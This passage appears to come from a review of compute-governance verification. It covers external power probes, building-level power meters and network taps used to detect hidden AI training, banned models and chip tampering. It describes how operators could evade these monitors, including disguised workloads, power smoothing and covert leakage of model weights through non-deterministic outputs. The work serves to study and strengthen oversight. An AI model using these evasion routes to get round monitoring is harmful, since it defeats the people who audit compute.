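A channel's custodian is whoever can alter a reading between the sensor and the verdict. Custody does not depend on what the channel measures. The chip's nine readings cover electricity, heat and data traffic, but all of them pass through the operator's software, so the operator can forge them together. They therefore count as nine corrupt channels in the sense discussed earlier. The auditor's probe measures the same electricity as one of the nine, but the operator cannot edit what it records.

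In *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity*, Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between changing what a program does and changing the record of what it did. In their example, an intruder breaks into a login service and edits its software log to make the break-in look like maintenance. A physically separate monitor reads the processor's trace and shows the missing steps. The researchers have built parts of this system but have not yet put them together.

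An operator who does not control the readings can still evade detection by changing the activity itself. All four disguises in the H200 experiment were changes of this kind. But he loses a good part of his speed when he has to disguise the computation from a probe, whereas he could train as usual if he were able to replay old readings.

An outside sensor can also detect side effects of evasion that the graphics chip's own readings don't show. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a power meter while it ran 49 jobs. Ordinary AI and scientific jobs drew 68 to 80 watts more than the graphics chip reported. Four of the disguises drew 180 to 230 watts more than the chip reported, because they kept the computer's main processor busy.

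*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a third option, running test computations on the chip and looking for delays caused by other work. This method doesn't require trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* what an auditor could learn from one meter on the building's power supply. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they used simulated ones. They took the simulation of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and built their own simulation of running models.

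Their detector looks for the rhythm of training. This rhythm drifts in real runs, for example when an overheating chip slows the others, so the detector tracks the changes. When the operator hid nothing, it recognised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only about two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of windows. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of windows. It did not slow the chips, but it made training less efficient. In an experiment with a very small model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. We don't know whether that figure would hold for a large model.

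Watching for longer helps the auditor a lot. Over the 288 five-minute windows in a day, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag an honest data centre about 3 times, compared with about 14 times for a disguised run that it recognised in only 5% of windows. A test that accumulated this evidence over a simulated day caught 87% of runs under the strongest disguise. It was set to accuse an honest operator about once in a thousand days. Nearly all the runs it missed would have escaped no matter how long the test ran.

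The meter detects a schedule rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues tested more elaborate classifiers on recordings of five kinds of work that were not training but had a similar power pattern, and the classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. One of the five did everything a training run does and then discarded the result, so no power meter could distinguish it from real training. An auditor would need another way to clear honest operators with regular workloads.

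The operator controls the equipment between the power meter and the chips, even though the auditor may own the meter. EasyRider smooths sudden changes in a rack's power use to protect the electricity grid, and an operator could install such equipment for that reason alone. With enough smoothing, the building's meter would detect no rhythm in the power use. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter, or adding a second one, between the smoothing equipment and the chips. If that equipment is inside the racks, a single meter on the building's supply is not enough, and the auditor has to measure power closer to the chips.

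### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Suppose an operator is allowed to run an approved model for customers but secretly runs a banned one on the same chips. Neither job involves training, so a power detector that looks for training would miss the violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse figures, such as the share of computing spent on training, reveal too little about compliance, and that auditors need evidence about individual jobs.

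*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence. An auditor would place a tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. A device at each tap would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

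Later, the auditor can pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The operator cannot substitute other data, because its hash would not match. A secure facility then repeats the declared computation on the recorded input and checks that it produces the recorded output. The banned model's answers would fail this check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking a random sample of such records to save work. As with the random inspection of honey, the sample is drawn after the operator can no longer change the records.

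Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Optical splitters copy the light in a cable, so the operator can check that only hashes reach the auditor, and the auditor can check that nobody has changed them. The device also removes ways an operator could hide a message, such as in the exact timing of data packets. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs, so neither can choose the outcome.

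The taps stop results from leaving the cluster but do not directly stop the hidden work. A forbidden training run whose results stayed in the building would send nothing suspicious through the cables, but it would still draw power. Network taps and power readings therefore cover different parts of the problem.

Some information could still get out through the taps. Repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same output, so the check has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could hide up to 40 megabits of data a second in those differences. In this worst case, someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove most of this hidden capacity, and some developers have already done so for their own models.

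The proposal also assumes that guards or sensors rule out any other way for data to leave, such as a hidden radio. It does not cover data centres that the auditor doesn't know about, which power meters would also miss. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the device in software but have not built it. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Nobody has tested how much harder it is to evade taps and power sensors together than to evade either alone.

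### Screening chips for tampering

Power measurements can also help an auditor or any buyer check the equipment itself. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tested this on a microcontroller, a small chip of the kind that manages motors and batteries in drones. They recorded its power use while it encrypted data, and trained a detector only on recordings of the original program. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector flagged 93.2% of recordings from a version with four malicious changes.

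Thummala and colleagues tested each change separately, and the results varied greatly. The detector flagged every recording with code meant to act only on a rare input, 99.8% of those with an added delay, and 53% of those with a change that slightly corrupted the output. It flagged none with a hidden command, because the encryption test never used that command. They say the method gives assurance only about the parts of a program that the test runs.

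The result for the hidden command is odd, though, because the paper describes it as no better than chance but reports an AUROC of 0, and chance would give 0.5. Taken literally, 0 means that every recording of the altered program looked more normal than every recording of the original. The two sets must then have differed in some way unrelated to running the command. A useful control would be to reinstall the original program, record it again and see whether the detector flags it.

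All the recordings came from one chip in one session. The evader in this study did not know the exact test inputs or the threshold. A buyer would also have to retrain the detector for each type of chip, and possibly after each software update.

### Access, privacy and calibration

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single H200, so their result may not hold even for other H200s. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on chip-reported readings from eight chip models, and it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth. When trained on only one consumer chip, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, so an auditor needs examples from varied chips. All nine chip models came from Nvidia, and no experiment used more than eight chips at once, whereas large training runs use tens of thousands.

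An operator may also object that a probe reveals too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and even users' text. Recording less detail might reduce this risk. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%, but they did not measure how much private information remained. The network taps give the auditor only hashes, although the secure facility still has to process the original data.

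Probes require physical access and, Gargiulo and Kulp think, probably continuous on-site monitoring. An auditor might not need to probe every chip, because large training runs use many chips at once. If hidden training used a tenth of a cluster, a random sample of 50 chips would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of the chips involved. This works only if the operator cannot tell which chips the auditor is measuring and move the training to others. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* proposes publishing the method and keeping the measurement schedule secret, but it is hard to clamp a probe onto a power cable without the people who run the building noticing.
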